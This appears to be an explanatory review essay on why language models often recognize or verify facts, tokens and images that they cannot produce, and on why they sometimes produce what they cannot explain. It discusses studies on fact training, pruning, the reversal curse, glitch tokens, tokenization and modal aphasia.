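For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If half of the proposals are wrong, *U*_V is 0.84 and the corrected score is 0.34. If only one proposal in ten is wrong, *U*_V is 0.81 and the corrected score is −0.09, so a user would do better to believe every proposal than to ask the model.

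All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they learned to produce them. At some points, verification was well above chance while production was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, fell smoothly throughout and did not reveal the gap.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. This plateau was higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts.

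In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer. The models switched to producing the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but they confirmed both when asked. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It is unsurprising because no training sentence said that the old answer had become false, and a disease can have two cures. It matters more for facts that allow only one answer at a time, such as who holds an office, because news reports often announce the new holder without saying that the previous one has left.

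The false statements were rather easy to reject. The researchers made them by pairing the invented drug with a real disease, for example by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. They avoided pairing it with a different invented disease because they thought such a question had no clear answer. A model could therefore answer every question correctly by accepting any statement about an invented disease and rejecting any about a real one, without linking the drug to its disease. Some of verification's early lead may come from this kind of familiarity. Pairing the invented disease with a drug from another invented fact would be a better test.

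### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Nobody outside AI companies knows what text their largest models were trained on, so Davidson and colleagues used subjects that people write about more or less often: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The false versions were close to the truth, with index values off by up to 2% and basketball scores off by one to ten points.

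The results resembled the stages of the training experiment. For the least covered facts, GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could neither produce nor verify the answer. As coverage increased, verification improved first and production caught up later. Production caught up for earlier years in share prices than in basketball, and it never fully caught up for the lottery. This may also explain why earlier work with Qwen-2 found no gap on a set of common questions, since the model had perhaps seen those facts often enough to produce and verify them.

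The gap can be useful when two people disagree about a score. For the 2013 games, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time. If it judges each person's claim separately, and the two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the true one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the false one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it accepts both or neither.

The averages over all three subjects are less convincing. Davidson and colleagues calculate the gap in their tables from verification scores that are not corrected for guessing, so a model that had learned none of the facts and guessed would have a gap of 0.5. The last column below rescales verification to the same scale as production, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect verification scores 1.

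| Model | Production | Verification, uncorrected | Published gap | Verification, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

After rescaling, the gap between verification and production practically disappears. Except for the smallest GPT model, the scores are about what they would be if models verified exactly the facts they can produce and guessed at the others. The published gap grows as models get smaller, mostly because smaller models guess more. A gap remains in some parts of the data. For the 2013 basketball games, GPT 5.4's rescaled verification score is 0.68, compared with 0.50 for production, so production must score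 higher than verification in other parts. The training experiment doesn't depend on this correction, because verification there was above chance when production was close to zero.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in the weekly Billboard song chart. They asked models whether a song held a certain position in a certain week, when it had held that position one to five weeks earlier or later. For both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the odds of rejecting such a statement were about 40% lower than for a random song from the top ten. Davidson and colleagues interpret this as a trace of superseded facts. But for Gemini, the effect was about as large for songs from later weeks as for songs from earlier weeks, and a song from a later week cannot be an outdated answer. The models may instead be mixing up neighbouring weeks.

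Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to medium hardly changed production. Reasoning helped much more in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed after it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. When models built for reasoning were allowed to reason, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. The two studies may differ because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, or because of the material, since a share price is hard to work out by reasoning.

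Part of the gap between encoding and recall also comes from how the terms were defined. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four other tests.

### Removing half of a model's weights

Developers often prune a model, removing weights to make it cheaper to run, and then check the result with multiple-choice tests. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these tests can fail to detect damage. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, which ranks weights by their size and by the activations they act on, and compared the original and pruned models on 200 questions in each of nine languages.

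Each question was asked both as an open question and with four answer options, and the main analysis included only questions that the model had answered correctly both ways before pruning. After pruning, the model still recognized the correct answer but could no longer produce it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Averaged over languages, the rate was 28% for Qwen3-8B and higher for the two other models, at 39% for Mistral-7B and 50% for Phi-3-mini.

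Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare because the two formats start from different levels. Wen and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the accuracy that the format had to lose. With *D* for this share, the gap is

$$\Delta_{PR} = D_{\text{open}} - D_{\text{choice}}$$

When the model chose from listed options, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of a possible 65 points, a loss of 0.05. The mean loss in open production was 0.21. When the prompt listed the options but the model had to write the answer, the loss was 0.10.

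Pruning seems to have moved many correct answers slightly down the model's ranking of possible next tokens. For recognition-only errors, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000, compared with 17 for questions the intact model had already failed. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so even a small drop loses the answer, but sampling often recovered it. When Wen and colleagues drew ten answers per question, the correct one appeared for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after, while greedy accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%.

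Recovery differed a lot between languages. Drawing ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned model's greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali, the language with the most recognition-only errors. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the damage from pruning from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5 in Swahili, but only from 10 to 7.5 in Bengali. The view that the pruned model still has the answer but ranks it a few places lower therefore fits Swahili much better than Bengali.

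Wen and colleagues also found that a list of options does more than show the model what an answer looks like. The intact model's accuracy was 46.9% without a list, 42.2% with three wrong options, and 75.8% when the list included the right answer.

The wrong options may also have been too easy to rule out. They were answers to other questions, so many would have been the wrong kind of answer. Wen and colleagues replaced them with the answers spelled most like the correct one, and the overall recognition-only rate barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%. But similar spelling doesn't guarantee that an answer is plausible. For a question about a date, for example, the wrong options should be other dates from the same period, which this control doesn't ensure.

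The scoring may also exaggerate the losses, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the expected wording. In the paper's example, the intact model's answer for when the Azores were discovered was "around 1427" and the pruned model's was "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues treat the second answer as wrong, but it is only less precise. The prompts also included the passage containing the answer, so the study measures how pruning affects reading and answering rather than recall from memory.

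### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that show up in a model's activations but not in its answers. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

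They pair each correct answer with wrong ones and define knowledge of a fact, *K*, as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The scores can come from any method, so *K* can be compared directly between a model's output probabilities and a probe trained on its activations. If the probe gives a higher *K* than every method based on output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

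One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B had two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranked only three pairs correctly, because "BMW" was far ahead with 76% and "Volvo Buses" came below all four wrong answers. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and reading the probability of "True", ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

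Across the three models, the probe's *K* averaged 40% higher in relative terms than the best score from output probabilities, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. In 7.2% of questions, both were true and the answer's probability was also below 1%.

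The result seems to show that the models contain information about the right answer, and that the probe hadn't just learned to spot some superficial feature of correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions, using answers that the models themselves had produced by greedy decoding as the correct examples. If it had only learned to prefer likely answers, it would have ranked the correct answers to the test questions low, because the models were very unlikely to produce them. As with other probe results, this doesn't show that the models can use the information.

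The probability of "True" is closer to a test of recognition because it reflects the model's judgment of a given answer. In every comparison, it ranked answers better than the probability of producing them did, so the models could recognize some answers that they were unlikely to give.

### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known failure to state a learned fact. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. When a training sentence gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 97% of the time. When the sentence gave the name first, the model never could, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79%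 of the time but, given one of those parents, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

Berglund and colleagues saw this as a failure to draw a simple logical conclusion from the training data. Later work points to word order. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the training objective, and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that it largely goes away when models are trained on facts in both orders. Next-token training teaches a model to predict later text from earlier text, so if the name always comes first, the model never has to predict it from the text that follows.

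Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by training models to fill in masked parts of a sentence. Models that sometimes had to fill in the first name in the sentence could answer reversed questions; one was 86% accurate on facts about invented celebrities. When the researchers never masked that name, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they tried this. Even in the successful models, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the researchers used a probe and found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seem to store the two directions separately, although the probe could only have detected a linear relationship.

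The frontier models in Calderon and colleagues' study still do worse on reversed questions, but the difference is much smaller. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2. The difference disappeared when the models were given multiple-choice options. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

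A model can choose the right answer to a reversed question even if it has learned the association in only one direction. Suppose it has learned only that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Asked which band played its first gig there, it may fail to produce the name. But given four bands to choose from, it can recall where each one first played, using only the direction it has learned. Success on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show, as Calderon and colleagues conclude, that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one.

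An earlier experiment supports this interpretation. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six models on the invented celebrities and tested them with and without four answer options. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B when the question gave a description and asked for the name. The production scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and guessing among the options would score 25%.

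| Order in the training sentences | Produces the name | Picks the name from four |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The name-first result is the reversal curse, but the model can recognize the answer it fails to produce. In the description-first result, the model can produce the name but is barely better than chance at picking it from a list. The other five models showed the same pattern.

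Lin and colleagues propose that models begin from names when they answer such questions. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and most of the recalled facts had a name as their subject. Starting from a name works if training taught the model to go from names to descriptions, but fails if it taught only how to go from descriptions to names. It is unclear why a model that can produce the name from the description doesn't do that first and then look for the name among the options. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not help. Adding multiple-choice examples to the training data improved results only for the people in those examples.

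### Is one memory strength enough?

The simplest account of all these results is that each possible answer has a single strength, as in the signal-detection example. The model confirms an answer if its strength is above a fixed threshold. To produce the right answer, the model in effect needs its strength to pass a second, much higher threshold, because it has to be stronger than thousands of other possible answers.

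This account explains why models recognize a fact before they can produce it, since a fact's strength passes the lower threshold first as training increases it. When unrelated training weakens the fact, its strength falls below the higher threshold first, so the model stops producing it while still recognizing it. The account also explains why models confirm both the old and the new answer after an update. If the threshold for confirming is 2, the old answer has a strength of 3 and the new one has a strength of 5, the model will produce only the new answer but confirm either. On this account, Davidson and colleagues' finding that production takes more exposure follows from the number of rivals and is not a separate explanation.

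The averages in the pruning study also fit a signal-detection account. Accuracy with four options fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, which corresponds to a fall in *d*′ from about 2.45 to 2.25. At a *d*′ of 2.45, the intact model's 46.9% in open production implies a little over 100 candidates. With the same number of candidates, a *d*′ of 2.25 predicts about 40%, and the pruned model scored 37.8%. So a loss of strength that has little effect on multiple-choice accuracy can explain most of the loss in production. The calculation is rough, because it fits the number of candidates to the intact model's production score and treats the wrong options as typical wrong candidates.

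The smallest Qwen models fit less well with the idea that recognition and production depend on one strength. If they did, pruning should have cut production by a larger share, but it damaged recognition at least as much, even after correcting for the different starting levels. Wen and colleagues suggest that small models have less redundancy, so pruning removes information that even recognition needs, but they did not test this.

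Hidden knowledge is also hard to explain with a single strength. In at least 7% of questions, the model practically never gave the answer that the probe ranked first. If one strength determined both the probe's ranking and the model's output, that answer would also be the one the model was most likely to produce. Two noisy measurements of one strength would sometimes disagree, but it would take a lot of noise to explain disagreements this large.

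Lin and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence against the idea that a single strength for each fact determines both production and recognition. Models produce the name much better after description-first training, but they do much better at recognition after name-first training. If more strength never hurts either score, the first result implies that description-first training makes the fact stronger, and the second implies the opposite.

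Two link strengths per fact, one for each direction, would be enough to explain this dissociation. Producing the name relies on the link from description to name, while choosing among names relies mostly on the link from name to description. Each test's score can still rise steadily as its own link strengthens. On this view, recognition and production don't need separate systems, because the two tests use different links and training can strengthen one without the other.

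Direction is unlikely to explain the whole factual gap, however. In both of the training sentences that Davidson and colleagues print for Hoibalbali, the disease comes before the drug, which is the order a model needs to answer a question about the cure. If the other sentences follow the same order, the model learned to verify the fact before it could produce it, even though training used the order that production needs. In that case, the number of competing answers is the better explanation, unless much of verification's lead came from false statements that were easy to reject.

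## What can a model read but not write?

A model can also fail with the tokens themselves, before it retrieves a fact. It has to learn each token separately as input and as output, and its training text doesn't always teach both.

### Tokens that the training text almost never contains

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different and smaller body of text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but rare in the model's, it becomes a token that rarely appears in training. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins drew attention to these "glitch tokens" with the example of " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that GPT-3 models could not repeat.

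In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for under-trained tokens in many open models. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 of the model's 993 most suspicious tokens turned out to be under-trained. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 of 993 were under-trained. Merging also leaves rarely used intermediate tokens in the vocabulary. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has a token for "TheNitrome", which was an intermediate step in building the token for the username "TheNitromeFan". Whenever the full name occurs, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one almost never reaches the model.

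When a token never appears in the training data, the effects differ between the model's input and output. The model looks up an input vector for each token in a text. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero, training adjusts that vector only when the token occurs. The input vector of an unseen token therefore stays short or gets shorter.

Output vectors change at every step. The model scores each token by multiplying its output vector with the network's final activations, and training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the others. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down, along with all the other unused ones, so their output vectors come to point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take the average output vector *u* of tokens known to be unused and calculate how far the output vector *w* of any other token points away from it:

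$$d = 1 - \frac{w \cdot u}{\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

A distance near zero suggests that a token may be under-trained. Land and Bartolo use this distance for models that share one table of vectors between input and output, and the length of the input vector for other models. They then test the top 2% of candidates with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next, and confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1%. In most models, the confirmed tokens make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

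A model can neither read nor write a token that is missing from its training text, because the token's input vector carries almost no information and the model has learned never to produce it. The clearest case of a token that a model can read but not write is the control marker that opens a text. The model sees this marker constantly as input, but it is never the correct next token. Land and Bartolo therefore expect that checking the length of the input vector will not detect such markers.

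Later methods detect glitch tokens from the model's behaviour. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ask a model to repeat a token, prefill the answer up to where the token should appear, and search for the tokens that make the model most uncertain about what to write next. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 candidates were real glitch tokens, about 10% more than earlier methods found. The search probably favours tokens the model can't read, since a model with nothing to copy will be uncertain. Tokens that the model confidently replaces with others would be harder to find.

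### Is the failure in reading or in writing?

A model that can't repeat a token may have failed to read it or to write it, and tasks that don't require writing the token help separate the two. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome. The model answered properly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". When the researchers removed the space after "The", the tokenizer produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes. The answer was fluent, so the model had failed to read the token.

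In a much larger test, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026, *GlitchPatch*) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. They called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this standard, 12% to 20% of each vocabulary is glitches, far above Land and Bartolo's figures, mainly because the standard is much stricter. Tang and colleagues also tested tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo left out. Llama-3.1-8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about 9% of its vocabulary, and failed only on spelling or counting for thousands more. The model must have seen most of these tokens in training.

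The repair alters the input and leaves the model itself unchanged. For each glitch token, a program tests up to eight sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text and keeps the best one if it passes further checks. The program then substitutes that sequence for the glitch token before the model reads the input. On prompts not used in the selection, the models passed all three tests for 85% of the former glitch tokens, and for 82% of those they had previously failed to repeat.

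Since the output weights are the same before and after, most of these failures must have begun when the model read the token. But this doesn't show that a model can write the glitch token itself, because it can copy the string using other tokens, and any sequence that spells the right text is scored as correct. The token may therefore be defective as both input and output, even if the model has trouble only with reading the string and can still write it.

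GlitchEdit, an older repair, supports the same conclusion. It mixes the faulty token's vector with those of normal neighbours. Tang and colleagues found that it fixed 59% of glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, which keeps separate tables for input and output. Repairs to the activations in the middle of the network did worst, averaging 25% over the ten models.

Even the best repair doesn't fix every glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in the vocabulary, so they can't be replaced. In a further test on five models, exact copying of text that contained glitch tokens improved from 39.5% to 65.7%, but about a third of the copies were still wrong. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

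### Words in unfamiliar pieces

The repair works because models can often read sequences of tokens that their tokenizer would never produce. A vocabulary usually allows many ways to split a word. For example, " cat" might be one token, or a space followed by "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". The tokenizer always produces the same split, called the canonical tokenization, so the others almost never appear in training.

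In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 benchmarks, splitting the questions into tokens other than the canonical ones the models' tokenizers produce. With random splits, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance on average, Llama-3.1 87.7% and OLMo-2 73.1%. With every word split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models still wrote their answers in canonical tokens, so they can read these other splits but would hardly ever write them. No user would notice this because the text looks the same however it is split.

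The averages overstate how much performance the weaker models keep, because even a model that guesses keeps part of its score on multiple-choice questions. On the harder set of the ARC science questions, random splitting lowered OLMo-2's score from 77.0% to 39.6%. OLMo-2 kept about half of its original score, but only 28% of the portion above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen-2.5 kept 97% on the same measure.

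A model can evidently read text that is split into tokens differently than in its training, and the unfamiliar split can even improve its accuracy. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, as people do when they write commas, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

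The results are less impressive for tasks that depend on exact letters. Misreading a few words may not change a model's answer to a benchmark question, but it does cause errors on a spelling test. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules behind the glitch tokens, the tokenizer also began to split some ordinary words differently. Without the rule for "rastructure", for example, "Infrastructure" was split into three tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B no longer passed the tests for it. Between 6% and 10% of the previously normal tokens now failed at least one test.

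Base models show a gap between reading and writing when a prompt is split into single characters. They produced garbled text like "I aam glade tio hear", but it sometimes still fitted the request. Zheng and colleagues asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words and correct any typos. The base version scored 90.8% and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%, so the base model could both recognize the words and write them, and an inability to do either doesn't explain its garbled continuations.

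Zheng and colleagues think that both models treat the odd splitting as bad spelling, and that the base model continues the bad spelling because it is trained to continue text in the same style. To support this, they gave both models a misspelled word and an oddly split correct word and asked which was misspelled. Both answered at close to chance. This is the weaker half of the evidence, because a model that didn't understand the question would also score 50%.

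Their training experiments are more convincing. They fine-tuned a small base model on instructions and responses, and about 79% of the words it then wrote were common English words. The share dropped to 7% when they removed the markers that separate the instruction from the response. It was only 18% when they kept the markers but filled both turns with parts of a single continuous text. The model has to learn that its answer is a separate piece of writing that needn't resemble the prompt. On this account, the base model could already write the words but didn't because of how it had learned to continue text.

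### When no output fits

A model might also represent something for which no token exists. Its final step turns the token scores *z* into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the model always produces some token. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with scores of 12, 11 and 10. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. So if every token fits badly, the probabilities may not show it.

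The popular example is the seahorse emoji. It doesn't exist, but several chatbots have insisted that it does and then produced a series of fish and horses. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarises an analysis by Theia Vogel, who read the activations of intermediate layers as if they were the final ones. These activations seemed to combine "seahorse" with "emoji", and the output layer then produced the nearest available emoji. Spicker concludes that the model's knowledge is correct and the only problem is its output vocabulary.

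The seahorse emoji is weak evidence for a gap between reading and writing. A missing token doesn't stop a model from writing a character, because the model can write it as a series of byte tokens. The seahorse emoji has no such series, since Unicode never assigned it a code. The belief that it exists is a factual error that many people share, as Vogel points out in a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* (2025). A model without that false belief can write that there is no such emoji. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI did this, while ChatGPT got stuck in a loop. The mechanism that Spicker describes could explain why the wrong emoji are so close to the target, but finding "seahorse" in an intermediate layer doesn't show that this representation causes the model's choice of emoji.

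### Children and small models

Children understand more words than they produce. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) cites a study by Bornstein and Hendricks that found this gap among more than 100,000 children. Psychologists have mostly looked for causes specific to speaking, such as control of the mouth or the wish to communicate.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Language production is harder than comprehension for children and language models*, proposed that the gap between production and comprehension comes from the tasks themselves. A speaker has to select one particular word, while a listener usually chooses among a few responses that the situation allows. Language models face this difference but not the other proposed causes, so Hu and colleagues tested text-only models and models that also process images. Both kinds showed the gap. As in children, it was smaller in models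 with more training and larger for predicates (words such as verbs that describe what something does or is like) than for nouns.

The proposal is close to the signal-detection account, in which production is harder because more answers compete. It also agrees with Ferreira and Xu (2020), who modelled how young children apply words too broadly, as when a child calls a horse a dog. Their model used a single system for speaking and understanding and still predicted the difference between the two that laboratory studies had found. The models show that a gap can arise without motor control, but they don't rule out that motor control adds to the gap in children. If the number of alternatives fully explained the gap, it should disappear when speaker and listener choose from equally many.

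If the gap shrinks with training, it should be wide in languages with little training text. In the pruning study, production declined more in Swahili and Bengali than in English, which fits this prediction, but the models were damaged and had been given a passage containing the answer. A better test would measure how well an intact model understands and writes the same sentences in such a language.

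The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. In *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026) trained small models of the same design on 10 million words each, taken from different sources. To test production, they gave each model 100 sentence openings to complete, half from children's speech and half from web text, and a separate language model judged whether the completed sentences were acceptable. To test comprehension, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to the correct and incorrect sentences in pairs such as those in Zorro and MultiBLiMP.

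| Training text | Acceptable, openings from children | Acceptable, openings from the web | Zorro | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 92.8% | 44.1% | 73.8% | 58.6% |
| Educational web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 76.6% | 91.0% |
| Web text, sentences of up to six words | 59.9% | 38.2% | 68.7% | 52.9% |

In the first two rows, the model trained on speech to children writes better sentences, even from web openings, while the web-trained model does better on the pairs. A single language skill that raised every score couldn't produce this pattern. But the two models learned from different texts, so the result doesn't show that either one has separate systems for reading and writing.

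Both halves of the contrast also have simpler explanations. The sentences in MultiBLiMP come from collections of real text, where many words are probably unfamiliar to a model trained only on speech to children. Zorro uses only words that occur in recordings of children and their carers, and on that test the web-trained model leads by less than three points. In production, a model that writes short, simple sentences has fewer chances to make a mistake. Given the opening "I like to play with my" after a tenth of its training, the model trained on speech to children wrote "toys", while the web-trained model wrote "be a few of the world". Limiting the web text to short sentences closed about a third of the gap on children's openings. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that web-trained models attempt structures too complex for them. Part of the production gap would then come from differences in what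 the models attempt to write.

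## What can a model produce but not explain, judge or describe?

Small models trained on speech to children write better sentences than their scores on sentence pairs suggest. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) had already argued more broadly, in *The Generative AI Paradox*, that the large models of that time could produce expert-looking text and images without the understanding an expert would need.

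### The Generative AI Paradox

A generative model learns by reproducing the work of people who understood what they were doing, so it may become good at such work whether or not it understands it. People usually have to understand a kind of work before they can do it at an expert level. With *g* for how well someone produces answers to a task *t*, and *u* for how well they understand such answers, the hypothesis is

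$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \varepsilon$$

The hypothesis is that a person who produces answers as well as a model does should understand them better, by some clear margin ε. It compares models with people, so it can hold even when a model is better at recognition than at production. Suppose (with invented scores) that a model gets 60 for production and 80 for recognition, while a person who also gets 60 for production gets 95 for recognition. The person's recognition score is 15 points higher, so the hypothesis holds if ε is below 15.

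West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. One was the selective test, in which a model writes an answer and, separately, picks the correct answer from a set of candidates. They ran it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets, including dialogue, summarization and common sense. Crowd workers also did the selection task and judged whether the models' written answers were correct. The human production score came from the workers' judgments of reference answers that other people had written. At least one model scored higher than people at production but lower at selection on 10 datasets, and both models did on seven.

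GPT-4's selection score depended heavily on which wrong options it was given. It chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the other summaries were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate with both kinds, so harder options don't explain the whole gap. The comparison is still a little unfair to the models, because selecting a summary requires finding subtle errors in text someone else wrote, while a model writing its own can stick to safe claims and any adequate summary counts.

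In the interrogative test, a model answers questions about a passage it has just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends building a house spent years sketching designs, then answered that they had sketched only one design. Both models made such errors frequently, and crowd workers who read the same passages did better. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. That assumption seems safe for short passages.

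The evidence from images is weaker. Midjourney drew the pictures and other models judged them, so no single model did both. West and colleagues also assumed that people draw worse than Midjourney. The image models were less accurate at producing images than at selecting them, so the paradox appears only when they are compared with people.

### Judging and explaining in newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and newer models don't always lag behind people in recognition. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), people and models tried to tell human answers from AI answers. GPT-5's answers were more humanlike than earlier models' answers, which made the task harder for people, but GPT-5 was also better at the task than those models.

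Models still have trouble noticing that something is missing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with deliberate errors. All the models missed the error in 69 definitions, and 62 of those errors were structural, such as the removal of a necessary phrase. One altered definition of "conversational" left out that the interaction is between the user and the system, so it also covered interaction between two machines. Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning turned on, supplied the condition missing from a definition of a way of loading memory pages, but still accepted the definition. It seems to have judged its own completed version instead of the one it was given, a mistake people also make when they proofread.

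*TempoBench* (2025) compares carrying out a process with explaining it. Frontier models got between 75% and 96% of the steps right when they simulated a system step by step. When they had to name the conditions that a result depended on, at least a third of the conditions each model named were unnecessary. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the necessary conditions but named roughly as many unnecessary ones. Reasoning models named fewer unnecessary conditions but missed about half of the necessary ones. The simulation and explanation scores measure different things, so the size of the gap between them means little, but a model can evidently follow a process well without being able to identify what caused the result.

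### Drawing what the model cannot describe

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found in *Modal Aphasia* that unified multimodal models, which can both write and draw, often can't put into words what they can draw accurately from memory. They call this failure modal aphasia.

The researchers chose nine famous, detailed film posters because training data probably includes many copies of such posters but few detailed descriptions of them. ChatGPT-5 drew each poster and, in a separate conversation, described it without seeing a picture or searching the web. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a list of requirements for each poster and graded the image and the description against it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The images failed about 6% of the requirements and the descriptions failed 45%. For example, Harry holds the Sword of Gryffindor on the poster for the second Harry Potter film,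 but ChatGPT-5's description gave him a lit wand.

About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were inventions or wrong details, even though the prompt asked the model to put accuracy before completeness. The 45% is probably somewhat inflated, because whenever the researchers found a major invention, such as an extra character, they added its absence to the list of requirements. They found major inventions only in the descriptions, so these added requirements counted almost entirely against the descriptions. Minor errors of detail, which are a fairer comparison, were still about five times as common in the descriptions as in the images.

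The sample was small, with nine posters and one model. Aerni and colleagues left out Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok because neither could reproduce the posters. They also did not know how ChatGPT-5 works internally. It may pass requests to a separate image generator, although they think any such generator would work from representations the model can also turn into text.

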